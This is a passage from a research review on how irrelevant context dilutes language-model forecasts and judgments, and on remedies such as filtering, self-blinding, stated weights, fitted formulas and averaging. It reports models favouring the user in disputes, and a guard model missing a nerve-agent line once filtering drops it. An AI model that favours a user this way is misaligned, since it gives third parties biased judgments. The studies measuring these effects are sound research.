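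The models' accuracy followed a similar pattern. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first tenth of closely related passages accounted for 58% of the total loss in accuracy. Gao and colleagues conclude that ordinary filtering helps mainly because it shortens the prompt. They measured whether models found an answer, so the effect on a probability could differ.

Hiding a fact seems to work better than telling a model to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (Christian and Mazor, 2026), models tended to favor the user when judging disputes between the user and someone else. The researchers gave each model the verdict of a copy of itself that couldn't tell which party was the user. A Qwen model accepted this verdict in 85% of cases and a GPT model in 79%. This left much less bias than simpler instructions did. When the models could consult such a copy themselves, they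 rarely did, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

The main risk of filtering is that it deletes something important. Suppose the correct forecast for the airline is 0.9, dilution lowers it to 0.70, and a good filter restores it to 0.88. If the filter deletes the credit renewal, the forecast drops to 0.5. A forecast's expected Brier score rises by its squared distance from the correct forecast, which is 0.04 for the diluted forecast, 0.0004 for the filtered one and 0.16 for the one without the renewal. The filter therefore improves the average score if it deletes the renewal in fewer than about a quarter of cases. A guard model has less room for error, because if the filter removes the one line about a nerve agent, the whole message gets through. Relevance also depends on the question. A drug allergy has no bearing on a patient's stroke risk but may affect which drug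 a doctor should prescribe.

Filtering can lower accuracy for other reasons. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), which studies errors in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B solved 66% of a set of competition problems directly and 58% with filtering, while Nemotron-7B solved 68% directly and 71% with filtering. Training may sometimes make a filter less necessary. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut the model's scores by 30–40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%.

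### Naming the decisive fact or stating the weights

A prompt could keep all the facts but ask the model to name the decisive one first. This should help if dilution comes from giving every fact equal space. No study seems to have tested such a prompt on dilution, but Jhang tried a related scratchpad that asked for a starting probability, then the shift due to the evidence, and the final estimate. On problems told as stories, the scratchpad lowered Nemotron 3.5's average error from 24.1 percentage points to 16.7. But it raised GPT-4o mini's from 15.7 to 25.4 and Gemma 4's from 11.1 to 15.4, and barely changed Qwen3-8B's. These averages include problems with unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 7, which may have added to the errors.

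Naming one fact does harm when the model names the wrong one, and the omissions that Pawar and colleagues found suggest it often would. Naming one fact could also do harm when no single fact is decisive, as in the choice among apartments with 80 features.

Someone who knows the right weights can put them in the prompt. A general weighting rule helped two Qwen models in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Weller and Barkett used an organization's past decisions to tell models which cues were strong, moderate or weak indicators. They then measured how closely each model's weights matched the organization's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the European Court of Human Rights, GPT-5.4-nano's score rose from −0.21 to 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to 0.63. Models that already matched the court well hardly changed.

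In consumer credit, no model scored above 0.21. The models gave more weight to cues such as the applicant's checking account and the length of the loan, but not to sex or foreign-worker status, which had influenced the historical decisions. Their failure to copy the stated weights may be welcome here. It also shows a drawback of the method, since weights taken from past decisions can carry over past discrimination.

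Telling a model how its weights differ from the target is riskier. After such feedback, Grok 4.1 Fast approved 99.5% of credit applicants, up from 37.5%.

### Fitting a formula to the sub-answers

A developer can instead ask the model each sub-question separately and weight the answers using a regression fitted to past cases with known outcomes. A sub-question that doesn't help predict the outcome should get a weight near zero. The developer then tests the regression on cases that weren't used to fit it.

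Weller and Barkett's court study contains a formula of this kind. GPT-5.4-mini coded 45 yes-or-no features of each case, such as delays and access to a lawyer. A formula fitted to these answers ranked a case with a violation above one without a violation 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the credit applicants, a formula fitted to 20 recorded facts was right 71.5% of the time, while the five models were right 44–54% of the time. Only the formula had learned from past decisions, so this comparison doesn't show that the models combined the facts badly.

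Fitted weights need a lot of data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu had a median of six conversations per person and could estimate each person's weights only poorly. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better formula that treated everyone alike. With few past cases, equal weights on well-chosen questions may be safer. A formula also can't account for a fact that none of its questions cover. If a regulator grounds the airline's planes, a formula without a question about this will still give 0.9.

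### Averaging answers

Averaging a direct answer with a reasoned one helps when their errors differ. It raised recall in one of the safety tests by Chegini and colleagues, but required running the model twice. Averaging can't undo dilution that affects both answers. In the invented example, averaging the direct answer of 0.80 with the reasoned answer of 0.70 gives 0.75. If the correct forecast is 0.9, this is better than the reasoned answer but worse than the direct one, so a developer who knows from past outcomes that direct answers are better should use those alone.

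A variant that takes less compute is to request several estimates in one reply and average them. Jhang's study tested this and found mixed results. In one experiment, models estimated a quantity after comparing it with an irrelevant random number. On an index where 1 means that the estimate moved fully with the random number, asking for five weighted estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

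In a different experiment, the models were told what had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been near 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b about 10 points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer. Averaging may partly explain gpt-oss-120b's loss, because a single low estimate pulls the average down and no estimate can go above 100% to offset it.

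A later experiment compared four kinds of request across four models. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on problems that required Bayes' rule and on problems that stated the same rates as either successes or failures.

| Request | Bayes' rule | Successes or failures |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic in steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
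| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Step-by-step arithmetic nearly eliminated the errors, as we would expect when a problem has an exact solution. Using several weighted estimates doubled the error on Bayes' rule problems. On the other problems, Gemma 4 accounted for most of the apparent gain, and the other three models got 2.8 points worse on average.

Asking models for weights as well as estimates raised the error on Bayes' rule by 2.75 points compared with asking for estimates alone. The weights themselves had little effect, since averaging the same estimates equally changed the error by only 0.05. The request must therefore have changed the estimates that the models produced. Estimates written in one reply also depend on one another, so averaging them is no substitute for averaging separate runs.
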